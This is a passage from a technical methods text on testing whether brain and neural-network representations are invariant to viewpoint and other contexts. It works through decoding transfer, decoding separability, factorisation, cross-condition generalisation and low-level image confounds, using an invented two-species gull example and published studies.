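The formula also assumes that the decoder has learned the species direction perfectly. With 16 training birds of each species and 1,000 units that vary independently, random errors would leave the difference between the two sample means about 70 degrees from the true direction. A decoder that used this difference as its weights would score only 75% on new birds at the training orientation. If the species direction then turned by 60 degrees, the score would fall to about 63%. Reading an angle directly from that 63% would be wrong, because most of the loss comes from the small training set. Activations in real networks vary in a more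 organised way, which should make the errors smaller, but the score at the training orientation is still needed for comparison.

### Why success is weaker evidence than failure

Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018), in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*, work out what decoding results imply about the underlying code. For the gulls, their framework gives four conditions, from strongest to weakest:

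1. Encoding separability: for each species, the distribution of activation vectors is the same at every orientation.
2. Decoding separability: for each species, the distribution of the decision variable is the same at every orientation.
3. Classification accuracy invariance: accuracy is the same at every orientation.
4. Classification accuracy generalisation: accuracy is above chance at every orientation.

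Each condition guarantees the ones below it but not the ones above it. For example, if the activation vectors have the same distribution, any fixed decoder must produce the same decision variables and therefore the same accuracy. An above-chance transfer score establishes only the fourth condition, which is not evidence for encoding separability, whereas a clear failure of any condition is evidence against it. Soto and colleagues therefore argue that researchers usually apply the test the wrong way round.

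The difference between the first two conditions is harder to see. Suppose A's mean moves from (2, 0) to (2, 3.46) when the birds turn, and B's from (−2, 0) to (−2, −3.46). The species direction has turned by 60 degrees and the distance between the means has doubled. But the side-on decoder reads only unit 1, where the means are still 2 and −2. Its decision variables have the same distribution as before, so its accuracy is still 97.7%. In general, if δ is the change in a species' mean vector, a linear decoder with weights w is unaffected by the change whenever w·δ = 0. In a layer with more than one unit, infinitely many decoders satisfy this equation for any given δ.

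Reversing the test reveals the change in this example. A decoder trained on the facing birds scores almost 100% on new facing birds but only 84.1% on side-on ones. Researchers should therefore compare decision variables as well as accuracy in both directions.

Encoding separability is also stricter than most researchers need. If one unit in a layer responds to which way the bird is facing, the layer's activation vectors change with orientation even if the code for species doesn't. The first condition then fails for the layer as a whole, though it may still hold for the units that encode species.

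### False invariance in the visual cortex

Soto and Narasiwodeyar tried the usual transfer test on a brain area where they already knew the answer. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images, mostly respond to edges of a particular orientation in a particular part of the visual field. Their code for either property is therefore not invariant to the other.

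Five people each spent about eight hours in a brain scanner. They saw striped patches in one of four positions around the centre of a screen, with the stripes at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. To keep their attention away from the patches, they had to report which side of a small central ring had a gap. Each person completed about 3,240 trials, and the training and test data came from separate scanning runs.

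In the first analysis, a linear decoder learned to distinguish two positions, top right and bottom left, using stripes of one orientation. It transferred to other orientations significantly, and with very high accuracy, in all 20 combinations of five participants and four training orientations. V1 does not encode position invariantly, although this result would usually be interpreted as showing that it does.

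In the second analysis, the decoder learned the four stripe orientations at one position and was tested on them elsewhere. It performed above chance at the training position in eight of ten analyses. Two of those eight also produced significant transfer, which would have led to false conclusions about two participants. That is more than the test's 5% error rate would suggest, but eight analyses are too few to be sure that the true rate is higher.

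Position transferred easily because each voxel combines the activity of the neurons inside it. Neurons that respond to different positions are far enough apart to fall into different voxels. Neurons that respond to different orientations are close together within each voxel, so turning the stripes barely changes the pattern across voxels.

### Testing for failures of invariance

Soto and Narasiwodeyar added two tests to catch these errors, both of which treat invariance as the null hypothesis. The simpler one checks whether accuracy changes between contexts. It detected no change in the position analyses, where accuracy was near its maximum everywhere.

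The other was the decoding separability test, which compares whole distributions of decision variables. For side-on and facing gulls, it would go as follows:

1. Train the decoder on side-on birds.
2. Calculate the decision variable for new birds of species A, both side-on and facing.
3. Estimate a smooth distribution curve for each orientation.
4. Measure the area between the two curves, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.
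5. Do the same for species B and add the two areas.
6. Repeat the measurement with shuffled orientation labels to find out how large the total would be by chance.

With s = 4 and no shift, a 60-degree turn moves the average decision variable for A from 2 to 1 and produces an area of 0.77. The same happens for B, so the total is 1.53 out of a possible 4. In step 6, the researcher should randomly swap the two labels within each bird, because both images show the same individual. The side-on images must also show birds that were not used to train the decoder, because training on them could make the two distributions differ.

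In V1, this test found failures of invariance in 17 of the 20 position analyses, including at least one for every participant. For stripe orientation, it found failures in 8 of the 10 analyses but missed some that the accuracy test detected. Decision variables are therefore more informative when accuracy is near its ceiling, but this test isn't always more sensitive than the accuracy test.

It also needs a lot of data. The V1 study had roughly 135 presentations of most stimuli in each set of runs, while the gull set has only 20 birds per species at each angle, and many of those are needed for training. Soto and Narasiwodeyar suggest using the accuracy test for small datasets. For the gulls, one could also calculate how much each bird's decision variable changes and average the changes within each species. Suppose the average change is a rise of 1 for A and 3 for B. The mean of the two, 2,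 is the shift b. The difference between the species has fallen by 2, so they are closer together on the decision variable. These averages give the size and kind of change, which a p-value doesn't.

### Simulated codes with no tolerance

V1 is an imperfect example because a minority of its neurons respond regardless of orientation, so the transfer test could have detected a little genuine tolerance. Soto and Narasiwodeyar therefore simulated codes that were wholly context-specific.

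Each simulated brain had ten channels, or groups of neurons with the same preferences, whose activity was mixed in 100 voxels. In the first simulation, the channels had evenly spaced preferences in one context and random ones in the other. The researchers chose the second context's mixing weights to make its voxel patterns as similar as possible to the first's. They then trained a decoder in the first context and tested whether it could identify four stimuli in the second. Significant transfer occurred far more often than the nominal 5% at every noise level where decoding worked.

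Comparing accuracies between contexts detected the lack of invariance about 80% of the time at the lowest noise levels, but much less often as noise increased. When decoding accuracy was between 40% and 60%, with chance at 25%, combining this comparison with the transfer test still often led to the false conclusion that the representation was tolerant. The decoding separability test detected the lack of invariance in almost every run.

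Soto and Narasiwodeyar use a counting argument to argue that voxels don't need special tuning to look invariant. Ten channels in each of two contexts give a voxel 20 mixing weights. For the voxel to respond equally to a stimulus in both contexts, the weights must satisfy one equation, so four stimuli require four equations. That leaves 16 of the 20 dimensions free, or 80%. They take this to mean that most possible sets of weights would produce false invariance.

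That conclusion is too strong. A 16-dimensional subspace takes up none of the volume of a 20-dimensional space, just as a flat sheet takes up none of the volume of a room. Weights picked at random would almost never satisfy all four equations exactly. The argument shows that false invariance can arise in many ways, but not that it is common. It does support their advice to use as many different stimuli as possible, because each stimulus adds an equation.

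Their second simulation is more convincing because it didn't search for misleading weights. A separate population of neurons encoded the stimuli in each context, but the two populations had similar preferences and similar proportions in each voxel. The transfer test wrongly indicated invariance almost 100% of the time when the proportions differed only slightly between contexts, and about 30% of the time when the random changes were five times as large as the average weight. Adding the decoding separability test eliminated these false conclusions, although the researchers warn that it is less sensitive with real data.

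### Combining the two kinds of test

A significant transfer result is evidence against a wholly context-specific code, and a significant invariance test is evidence against an invariant one. Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend running both tests and interpreting them together:

| | Transfer not significant | Transfer significant |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant failure of invariance** | Inconclusive | Tolerance or invariance likely |
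| **Significant failure of invariance** | Specificity or sensitivity likely | Inconclusive |

Both tests were significant for position in V1, so the combined result is inconclusive.

A weakness of the table is that its conclusions depend on sample size. Few real codes are exactly invariant, so a large enough sample will reveal some change. As a researcher adds birds, a tolerant code will move from "tolerance or invariance likely" to "inconclusive", so better data will lead to a weaker conclusion. A small sample can also put a sensitive code in the favourable cell, because the invariance test may miss the change.

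It's better to decide in advance how much change still counts as tolerance. A researcher might require θ to be less than 45 degrees and estimate it with an interval over birds. If the whole interval lies below 45 degrees, the result supports tolerance. If it runs from 20 to 70 degrees, the researcher needs to test more birds. A larger sample narrows the interval, which makes the conclusion stronger instead of weaker.

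### What reading every unit solves

Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend treating any claim of invariance as tentative until direct measurements of neurons are available. In a network, the equivalent measurements are available from the start, so neither voxels nor changes in blood flow can distort the result.

But combining units before training the decoder can recreate the voxel problem. In the context-specific code from the earlier two-unit table, A's vector is (1, 0) side-on and (0, 1) facing, while B's is (−1, 0) side-on and (0, −1) facing. Averaging the two units gives 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B at both angles. The averaged code is invariant even though each original unit distinguishes A from B at only one angle. Averaging over positions in a channel map can have a similar effect, as can dropping principal components that contain the change between angles.

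The decoder also combines units, because it reduces the whole activation vector to one number. This can lose information even when the decoder reads every unit, since two groups of vectors that are completely separate in the full space can still overlap once the decoder projects them onto a line.

In a third simulation, Soto and Narasiwodeyar varied a code gradually from invariant to context-specific and measured how much the response distributions for one stimulus overlapped between contexts. The overlap calculated from the simulated neurons tracked the change in the code, with a correlation of −0.77. They then tried to recover this overlap from simulated voxels. Decision variables from a stimulus decoder had almost no correlation with the true overlap (−0.04). A decoder trained to tell the contexts apart did better, at 0.38, but explained only 14% of the variation. Using voxels caused some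 of this loss of information, so the decoders might do better on a network.

They conclude that no index is likely to measure invariance precisely from indirect recordings. The high correlation at the neuron level is encouraging for networks, where units are measured directly. However, estimating a full distribution over 1,000 units would require far more than 20 birds per species. An index based on how well the contexts can be told apart would also treat any information about orientation as a failure of invariance, even if the species code were unchanged.

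The cross-validated distance that Sandhaeger and Siegel propose is more practical. Any shift common to both species cancels out, but the distance depends only on means, so it could miss changes in the spread or shape of the distributions.

### Keeping pose without confusing it with identity

A layer can encode a bird's identity consistently across angles and still retain information about the angle. In a factorised code, turning the bird moves its activation vector only in directions perpendicular to those that distinguish identities. A decoder for identity can therefore be unaffected by the movement, while another decoder can use it to recover the bird's orientation.

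Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure this alongside invariance. For pose, the two scores are

factorisation = 1 − (pose variance within the identity subspace) / (total pose variance)

invariance = 1 − (pose variance) / (variance from all sources)

The researcher finds the identity subspace for gulls by averaging each species' activation vectors over all poses, applying principal component analysis to the averages, and keeping the components that explain 90% of the variance. In the full method, the subspace covers everything that varies except pose, including background and identity.

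In the invented codes below, all three layers have the same invariance score, but a decoder trained on side-on birds transfers in only one of them.

| Code | A, side-on to facing | B, side-on to facing | Invariance | Factorisation | Accuracy, facing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | (1, 0) to (1, 2) | (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Same direction | (1, 0) to (3, 0) | (−1, 0) to (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
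| Context-specific | (1, 0) to (0, 1) | (−1, 0) to (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

The first two codes show why factorisation matters. Turning the bird changes the activations by the same amount in both codes, but in the second it moves them along the species direction. This shift, b in the accuracy formula, makes the decoder label every facing bird as A.

In the third code, A averages (0.5, 0.5) over the two poses and B averages (−0.5, −0.5), so the identity subspace is the diagonal through those points. Turning either bird moves its vector at right angles to that diagonal, which gives a perfect factorisation score. Yet the side-on decoder gets no identity signal when the birds face the camera. Lindsey and Issa expect a fully factorised representation to be "highly abstract", meaning that a variable can be decoded consistently whatever the values of the others, but this example shows that the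 score alone doesn't guarantee that. A decoder trained at both angles could use the diagonal, but one trained at a single angle might never learn to.

Factorisation scores also depend on how the researcher scales the units. Soto and colleagues point out that only rigid transformations, such as rotations, are sure to preserve right angles. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but tripling the first unit's values turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only 37 degrees apart. Standardising the units can therefore change the score without changing the model. Random directions in a large layer are also nearly perpendicular, so a high score needs to be compared with a suitable control.

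### Factorisation in monkeys and networks

Lindsey and Issa first analysed existing recordings from two areas of the monkey visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in processing. The data covered 128 sites in each area and images in which object identity varied independently of pose and background. In both areas, identity was more factorised from the other properties than in a control with shuffled identities. Both factorisation and invariance increased from V4 to IT.

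Researchers tested whether factorisation helped with recognition by altering responses recorded from two areas of the monkey brain. They rotated the average responses to the objects so that differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. The rotation preserved the distances between the averages and the variation around each one, so invariance stayed the same while factorisation fell. A decoder's accuracy at identifying the object dropped sharply in both areas (chance was 1 in 64). This is good evidence that invariance alone doesn't explain how well these areas support recognition, although it doesn't show that the monkey's brain uses the responses as the decoder does.

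One study tested a range of image networks on 4,000 generated images. For each of 100 base scenes, it included 10 variations each of background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. The final layers of trained networks factorised all four properties more than an untrained network did. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting, but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. These results suggest that networks trained to recognise objects often keep information about pose, but represent it separately from object identity.

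More factorised networks also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better across 12 datasets, six from macaques and six from humans. Greater invariance to background and lighting was also associated with better predictions, but greater invariance to pose or viewpoint was not. The link with factorisation remained when the researchers considered only ResNet-50 networks, and when they measured factorisation using natural films. They acknowledge that the link is a correlation, and they did not train a network to be more factorised and then check whether it became more brain-like.

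The study's definitions of pose and viewpoint also matter for the gull question. Its pose changes rotated each object by up to 90 degrees either way about three axes, but also moved and resized it. Its viewpoint changes were crops of a flat picture, so they revealed no new side of the object. The study therefore doesn't isolate rotation in depth. Its identities were also different objects, not closely matched species.

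### Cross-condition generalisation performance

Factorisation describes how activation vectors are arranged, while cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) measures how accurately a linear decoder can use that arrangement to classify inputs from held-out conditions. Researchers train the decoder on some combinations of conditions, test it on others and average the accuracy over different choices of held-out conditions. For gull species, CCGP could be the average of the off-diagonal cells in the train-by-test matrix, or the average over eight runs that each train on seven angles and test on the remaining one, with new birds in every test.

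A layer can score poorly on the first version and well on the second, so the researcher should state which version a reported CCGP score comes from.

CCGP comes from research on abstraction in the brain. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna and colleagues describe an abstract variable as a feature shared by several examples. Neurons that discarded everything else about the examples could represent only that variable, so the researchers constructed representations of several abstract variables at once. They observed such representations in the monkey hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and similar ones in a simulated network.

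The simplest such arrangement for gulls is a parallelogram whose corners are the mean vectors for species A and B, each seen side-on and facing. The line from B to A has the same length and direction at both orientations, so θ is 0. If changing from side-on to facing moves both species' means perpendicular to that line, b is 0 and CCGP is high. If it moves them along the line, CCGP can fall to chance, so the researcher should report AUC as well.

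A high score for one pair of orientations can occur by chance. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 1,000 equally used dimensions and s = 4, a typical chance alignment would raise accuracy only to about 52.5%. But if a layer's activations vary mainly along 10 dimensions, a typical chance alignment would raise accuracy to about 74% or, equally often, lower it to about 26%.

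Shuffling the species labels doesn't test whether the species directions at different angles align by chance, because even a chance alignment is real and would recur with new birds. Averaging over many pairs of angles helps, since accidental scores above and below 50% tend to cancel out. The researcher can also rotate the species direction at each angle randomly within the dimensions that the layer uses, recalculate CCGP, and repeat many times. If the original score is higher than nearly all the random ones, the species directions are more consistent across angles than chance would explain.

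### Conclusions that each result permits

The conclusions below apply to a joint hold-out with enough birds to measure the scores reliably, and they assume that low-level image statistics can't explain the result. "Same-angle" scores come from decoders trained on some birds and tested on others, all at the same angle.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Same-angle scores are at chance at the test orientation | None about transfer | Whether the images show the difference and whether a non-linear decoder could read it |
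| Same-angle scores are high, but transfer accuracy and AUC are at chance | This decoder's species direction does not carry over | Whether the layer has a weaker feature that does |
| Transfer accuracy is near chance, but AUC is high | The species direction partly carries over and the activations have shifted along it | How far the direction has turned |
| Transfer AUC is well below 0.5 | The difference between species has reversed along the decoder's direction | Whether other directions keep the same sign |
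| Decoders trained at one angle fail, but one trained at several works at a new angle | The layer contains a species feature that extends to the new angle | Whether it extends to angles farther from training |
| Transfer is above chance but below the same-angle scores | The code is not wholly context-specific for this pair of angles | Whether it is tolerant or sensitive, and whether the alignment is accidental |
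| Transfer accuracy matches the same-angle scores, but decision variables change | The code is not exactly invariant, though it may be tolerant | Whether the change is small enough to count as tolerance |
| Accuracy and decision variables show no detectable change in either direction | The results are compatible with invariance along the tested directions | Small changes and changes in other directions |
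| The whole interval for θ lies below a limit set in advance | The species direction is tolerant by that definition | Changes in the spread of the activations, and angles outside the test |

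## Low-level image statistics as a rival explanation

In the invented gull set, suppose species A is on average 1.5 within-species standard deviations brighter than species B at all eight yaw angles. For a decoder that uses only average brightness, a threshold halfway between the species means is 0.75 standard deviations from each. The decoder therefore labels Φ(0.75), or 77%, of new birds correctly at every angle, and its AUC is 0.86.

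None of the tests described so far would reveal that this decoder relies on brightness. New birds of species A are also brighter, so the decoder still succeeds on the joint hold-out. Shuffling the labels gives a small p-value because the species do differ in brightness. The invariance tests also give positive results, because a unit that responds to brightness treats each species the same way at all eight angles. The layer does have an invariant code, but it is for brightness rather than for species, which the researcher wanted to study.

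Several small differences can raise a decoder's accuracy as much as one large difference. If nine independent statistics each differ by 0.5 standard deviations, a decoder that weights them equally also reaches 77%, because the differences combine to √9 × 0.5 = 1.5 standard deviations. A decoder that uses only one of the nine reaches 60%. With 20 birds per species, a standard t-test would detect each difference only about a third of the time, so a researcher who checks the statistics one by one will probably miss most of them.

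Simple statistics can also make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose both species have pale breasts, so that birds facing the camera are one standard deviation brighter than birds seen from the side. The brightness decoder trained on side-on birds is then only 68% accurate on those facing the camera, although its AUC is still 0.86.

### Which statistics survive a new bird or a new angle

Brightness is the average of an image's pixel values. Contrast usually means root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of those values. Brightness, contrast and the proportion of pixels of each colour don't depend on where the pixels are, so rotating or mirroring a picture leaves them unchanged. A decoder that relies on any of them will transfer almost perfectly between near-mirror views such as 90 and 270 degrees, if the light falls evenly on both sides of the bird.

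The spatial-frequency spectrum describes how much of an image consists of fine or coarse detail. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, and the spectrum gives the strength of each. Fine speckles on a gull's back strengthen the narrow stripes. Sorting the stripes by direction instead of width gives the distribution of edge orientations. Rotating the image by 45 degrees makes horizontal edges oblique, but rotating it by 180 degrees leaves every edge's orientation unchanged.

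The area of a bird's outline depends on the bird's size and its distance from the camera. If species A is 10% larger than species B in every dimension and the distance is fixed, A covers 21% more pixels at every yaw angle. Both species cover fewer pixels when they face the camera, so a decoder trained on side-on birds may label every facing bird as B, even though its scores still rank A above B. Cropping each picture so that the bird fills the frame removes the difference in area, but it also enlarges the plumage detail of the smaller species.

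A gull's profile and front view have very different outlines, but some other turns in depth leave the outline unchanged, because a silhouette doesn't show which end of the bird is nearer. If the camera is far away and level with a symmetrical gull, the silhouettes at 45 and 135 degrees are identical, as are those at 0 and 180 and those at 225 and 315. The eight views contain only five different silhouettes, or three if mirror images count as the same. A decoder that uses only the outline could therefore transfer from 45 to 135 degrees, even though those views aren't a near-mirror pair. To rule this out when testing 135 degrees, the researcher has to hold out all four oblique views. The researcher can also make the silhouettes differ by placing the camera well above the bird.

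Texture is the repeating fine pattern of a surface, such as speckling or barring. The background affects texture and the other low-level image statistics, even after the researcher replaces it with plain grey, because a larger bird covers more of the grey and so changes the picture's average brightness.

Each row of the table below assumes that the two species differ on average in that statistic. The in-plane column also assumes that a circular mask hides the traces of rotation.

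| Statistic | New exemplar | In-plane rotation | Rotation in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives, though the turn may shift both species |
| Colour | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the coloured part goes out of view |
| Contrast | Survives | Survives | Partly survives |
| Spatial-frequency spectrum | Survives | Survives if summed over all directions | Partly survives, because slanted surfaces look finer-grained |
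| Edge orientation | Survives if posture is similar | Survives only at 180° | Partly survives, since vertical edges stay vertical |
| Outline area | Survives at a fixed distance | Survives | The ranking survives, but the threshold may not |
| Outline shape | Survives if posture is similar | Length relative to width survives, but a pixel template doesn't | Survives between views with matching silhouettes |
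| Texture | Survives | Survives if its direction is ignored | Survives where the same plumage is visible |
| Background | Survives if it differs between the species | Its colour and brightness survive | Survives fully on a turntable |

Most entries in the exemplar column are positive because a statistic that separates two species on average will also separate new members of those species. Cross-exemplar decoding therefore does little to rule out low-level explanations. Decoding across rotations in depth does more, but it is least effective at ruling out explanations based on brightness and colour.

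### Confounds and field marks

Birdwatchers identify some gulls partly by the shade of grey on their backs. If a layer separates two species by that shade, it is using a real feature of the birds. But if one species looks brighter because its photographers worked on sunnier days, the layer may be separating the species by lighting. New photographs taken with other cameras and in other weather would distinguish the two cases, because only the plumage difference would persist.

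A mark that really distinguishes two kinds of bird can still be a confound for some claims. A layer that relies on back colour may separate the two kinds at any angle without representing the shape of the bill and head in the same way at any angle. The decoding score could be the same in either case, so researchers should decide which claim they are testing before choosing the controls.

Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck discuss the same problem in the human brain in *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*. They note that colour helps people tell fruit from tools, but people can still tell an animal from a tool in light too dim to judge colour. A brain region that represents the category shouldn't depend on colour alone. By the same reasoning, a model that recognises a gull species from its structure should still recognise it in a greyscale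 photograph.

When a brain region's activity reflects both categories and visual features, two explanations are plausible. In a diagnostic featural code, the region represents features such as roundness or furriness that happen to go together in a category. In a feature-based categorical code, it represents the category itself in a format built from such features. Once the researcher has accounted for the features, a category effect should remain only if the code is categorical.

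The distinction is harder to apply to two gull species. An image model receives only pixels, so every signal it has for species is a function of visual features. A residual effect means that the layer contains more than the features the researcher measured, but the rest could be another simple, unmeasured statistic. A researcher can't control for every visual feature if the category code consists of features, and Bracci and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit.

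A brain region or model can also prefer simple features because they are useful. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2022), in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex reflect the semantic informativeness of visual features*, link such preferences in the human brain to how much the features reveal about meaning. Bracci and colleagues point out that the fusiform face area prefers coarse detail and the centre of the visual field, whereas in early visual cortex the response to fine detail is strongest at the centre. People look directly at faces and rely on coarse detail to identify them, so this combination suits a region that processes faces and is hard to explain as inherited from earlier areas.

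### How much simple features can separate

Simple features in the first layer of a convolutional network can be enough to classify scenes well above chance. Greene and Hansen (2018), in *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks*, passed 2,250 photographs through an eight-layer network trained to recognise places and decoded the scene category from each layer. The photographs came from 30 categories, such as bamboo forests and stadiums, with 75 in each. Accuracy was 40.8% in the first layer, against a chance level of 3.3%. It rose to 90.3% in the sixth layer and was 84.6% in the last.

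The first layer only applies small filters to the image, so it can't recognise a stadium. Greene and Hansen had also given all the images the same average brightness and RMS contrast, and hidden the square frame with a circular window. The remaining colours, edges and coarse layout were still enough to classify the images at 12 times the chance level. But the categories were broad (ten indoor, ten urban and ten natural), so the first layer would probably separate two gull species much less well. The later layers' scores may also be somewhat high, because some of the photographs may have been in the network's training set.

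Studying a late layer doesn't avoid the problem. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, researchers scanned two monkeys while they looked at stripes tilted at 45 or 135 degrees. In one monkey, a decoder identified the tilt with 66.1% accuracy in the primary visual cortex, 57.5% in an area two stages later, and 63.8% and 59.9% in two areas near the end of the visual pathway. Chance was 50%. Tilt, one of the simplest image properties, could therefore still be decoded at a stage that neuroscientists associate with recognising objects.

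### Image properties and category patterns in the brain

In *Low-Level Image Properties of Visual Objects Predict Patterns of Neural Response* (2014), Rice, Watson and colleagues argued for a low-level explanation of category decoding. They scanned 20 people while they looked at grey pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. For every pair of categories, they measured how similar the brain patterns were across the ventral visual pathway, the series of areas that processes what an object is.

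They also described every picture with the GIST descriptor, a summary devised for scenes. It applies Gabor filters, which each respond to stripes of one width and direction in one small area. GIST uses 8 directions, 4 widths and a 4 × 4 grid of positions, so it turns each image into 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers. It contains no information about what the object is.

Categories with similar GIST values also had similar brain patterns, with a correlation of 0.79. Part of this was inevitable, because two sets of images from the same category, such as faces, resemble each other on both measures. Without the comparisons within a category, the correlation was still 0.53. If the brain patterns reflected category labels alone, image similarity shouldn't have predicted which different categories produced similar patterns. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation, and five categories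 give only ten pairs of different categories.

In a further experiment, closer to the fine-grained case, another 20 people looked at one photograph each of six famous men, including Brad Pitt and Rowan Atkinson. GIST similarity again predicted the similarity of brain patterns, with a correlation of 0.44, but the correlation fell to −0.03 when the team removed comparisons of a face with itself. The 0.44 therefore mostly reflects comparisons between identical pictures. Image statistics did not predict which different faces produced similar patterns across the whole pathway, although a weak correlation of 0.24 remained in one part of the fusiform gyrus. Rice and colleagues suggest that brain scans may be too coarse to show such differences between faces, so this result isn't good evidence that fine-grained decoding is free of low-level confounds.

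The same group developed this into a broader account in *Low-level properties of natural images predict topographic patterns of neural response* (Andrews, Watson and colleagues, 2015). On this account, regions that appear devoted to one category may consist of overlapping maps of simpler features that the category's members share.

Bracci and colleagues reply that GIST probably measures shape when the pictures show single objects on a plain background. In a scene, GIST describes the layout of the whole image, but in a picture of a shoe on grey, most of the edges lie on the shoe's outline. To check, they applied GIST to a set of 54 objects in which each of six categories contained the same nine shapes. GIST was partly correlated with shape but nearly independent of category, and activity in several high-level regions still correlated with category. In a set where all the faces are round and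 all the bottles are tall, that category effect would be impossible to distinguish from an effect of shape.

They also cite an experiment that rules out visual features as the explanation. Van den Hurk and colleagues played sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and other objects to people blind from birth. A decoder trained on the blind participants' brain patterns could classify the patterns of sighted people looking at pictures of the same categories. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reaches a similar conclusion from computer models fitted to brain responses, in which units selective for particular categories emerged without built-in assumptions about categories.

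The reply is convincing for broad categories in the brain, but image statistics could still confound a gull test. The same brain regions also responded to shape, and the category effect became clear only after researchers made shape and category independent.

### Photographs, drawings and turned faces

Changing the style of a picture removes some low-level cues while keeping the object recognisable. In *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images and Line Drawings*, Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023) showed people 48 objects as colour photographs, detailed line drawings and rough sketches. They recorded brain activity with fMRI and MEG, then trained decoders on one type of picture and tested them on another. Decoding transferred strongly between picture types from early stages of processing onward.

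Early transfer from photographs to drawings could mean that the brain quickly forms an abstract representation of each object, but it could also come from shared contours alone. Each category had only one exemplar, and an artist had made the drawings from the photographs, so most contours stayed in the same places. Early visual cortex responds to edges and could therefore respond similarly to both images. The experiment rules out colour as the explanation, but not outline shape. A gull version would have to test the decoder on drawings of birds that were absent from the training photographs, seen at new angles.

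Rotation studies have a different weakness because mirror-image views have equal brightness and contrast. If a face's average brightness is the same when it looks 45 degrees left or right, but different when it looks straight ahead, a region that responds to brightness will appear to group mirror images together. Ramírez, Cichy and colleagues (2014), in *The neural code for face orientation in the human fusiform face area*, scanned people who looked at faces and vehicles at several rotational angles. When they controlled for low-level confounds, activity in the face area was compatible with a linear angle code, in which the pattern changes steadily as the face turns and mirror views have no special similarity. The code was specific to faces and tolerated a shift in the picture's position.

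Ramírez and colleagues could not rule out some mirror symmetry if the region's overall activity level is part of the code. A later analysis of the same data, *Resolving discrepant conclusions regarding the representation of mirror-symmetric face views*, found none when it compared raw patterns by correlation. Its model predicts that subtracting the mean pattern first, or using Euclidean distance, will produce an artefact resembling mirror symmetry. For the gulls, the researcher should measure brightness and contrast at each angle before interpreting any advantage for near-mirror pairs, and check that the advantage doesn't depend on one way of comparing vectors.

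### Matching and equalising the images

The simplest control is to choose birds that already match. If species A is brighter than species B by 1.5 standard deviations, their brightness distributions overlap by about 45%, so a matched set would contain only about 9 of the 20 birds of each species. These would be unusual birds, mostly the darker members of A and the lighter members of B. Matching on several statistics at once would leave even fewer birds.

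Equalising keeps all the birds and changes the pictures instead. To equalise brightness and contrast, the researcher does the following for each image:

1. Find the pixels that belong to the bird.
2. Subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Multiply by a standard deviation and add an average that are the same for every image.

Using the whole picture in step 1 can create a new confound. Suppose every background has a brightness of 0.50 and every bird 0.70, but species A covers 20% of the picture and species B covers 30%. The pictures then average 0.54 and 0.56. Shifting both averages to 0.55 changes the backgrounds to 0.51 and 0.49, so a decoder can now identify the species from any patch of background.

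Equalising the spectrum is more drastic. The researcher breaks each image into striped patterns, sets each pattern to its average strength across the whole set, and reassembles the image. The stripes keep their positions, so a bird is usually still recognisable, but faint ripples spread into plain areas. According to *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, this control is ineffective for both brains and pre-trained networks. Far more of the human visual cortex processes the centre of the visual field than the edges, and the features that networks rely on also tend to lie near the centre of the image. Two images with the same overall spectrum can therefore still differ at the centre, which matters most to both.

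The same work recommends varying low-level properties deliberately instead of trying to eliminate them. For the gulls, this could mean brightening or darkening each picture at random. If the random changes have a standard deviation three times that of the natural variation between birds, a brightness decoder's accuracy falls from 77% to 59%. A sharper test is to train the decoder on the original pictures, then darken every test picture of A by 1.5 standard deviations and brighten every test picture of B by the same amount, which swaps the two species' average brightness. A brightness decoder would then score 23%, while a decoder that relied on bill shape should score about as well as before.

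All of these methods remove real differences between categories along with accidental ones. If A really does have a paler back, equalising brightness removes a feature that helps identify it, so a lower score afterwards doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

### Stimulus sets that separate shape from category

A researcher can choose images in which a statistic doesn't help predict the category, instead of removing the statistic. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used two grey-scale image sets chosen this way in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Set A has 32 objects, half of them animals. Half of the animals and half of the other objects are long and thin, and the rest are compact. Set B is the 54 objects described above, with one image for each combination of six categories and nine shapes.

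They checked the sets with a baseline decoder that used only GIST and linear discriminant analysis. For Set A, they trained it on one shape to separate animals from other objects and tested it on the other shape. For Set B, they took six of the nine shapes, trained on five and tested on the sixth, and repeated this for all 504 combinations of training and test shapes.

| | Shape from GIST | Category from GIST | Chance for category |
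|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 87.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Set B | 69% | 10% | 16.7% |

GIST could identify the shape but not the category of an object with a new shape. The below-chance score for Set A was 12 correct answers out of 32, which could easily be random variation from the 16 expected by chance.

The team then tested four networks trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. For each layer, they calculated how much the activation vectors differed between every pair of images, and correlated these differences with people's judgements of how much the objects differed in shape or in category. Most networks reflected shape from the first layer on. Correlations with category stayed near or below the significance threshold until the last few layers and peaked in the final one, at 0.34 to 0.42 for Set A and 0.24 to 0.37 for Set B. The final layers still reflected shape about as strongly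 as category.

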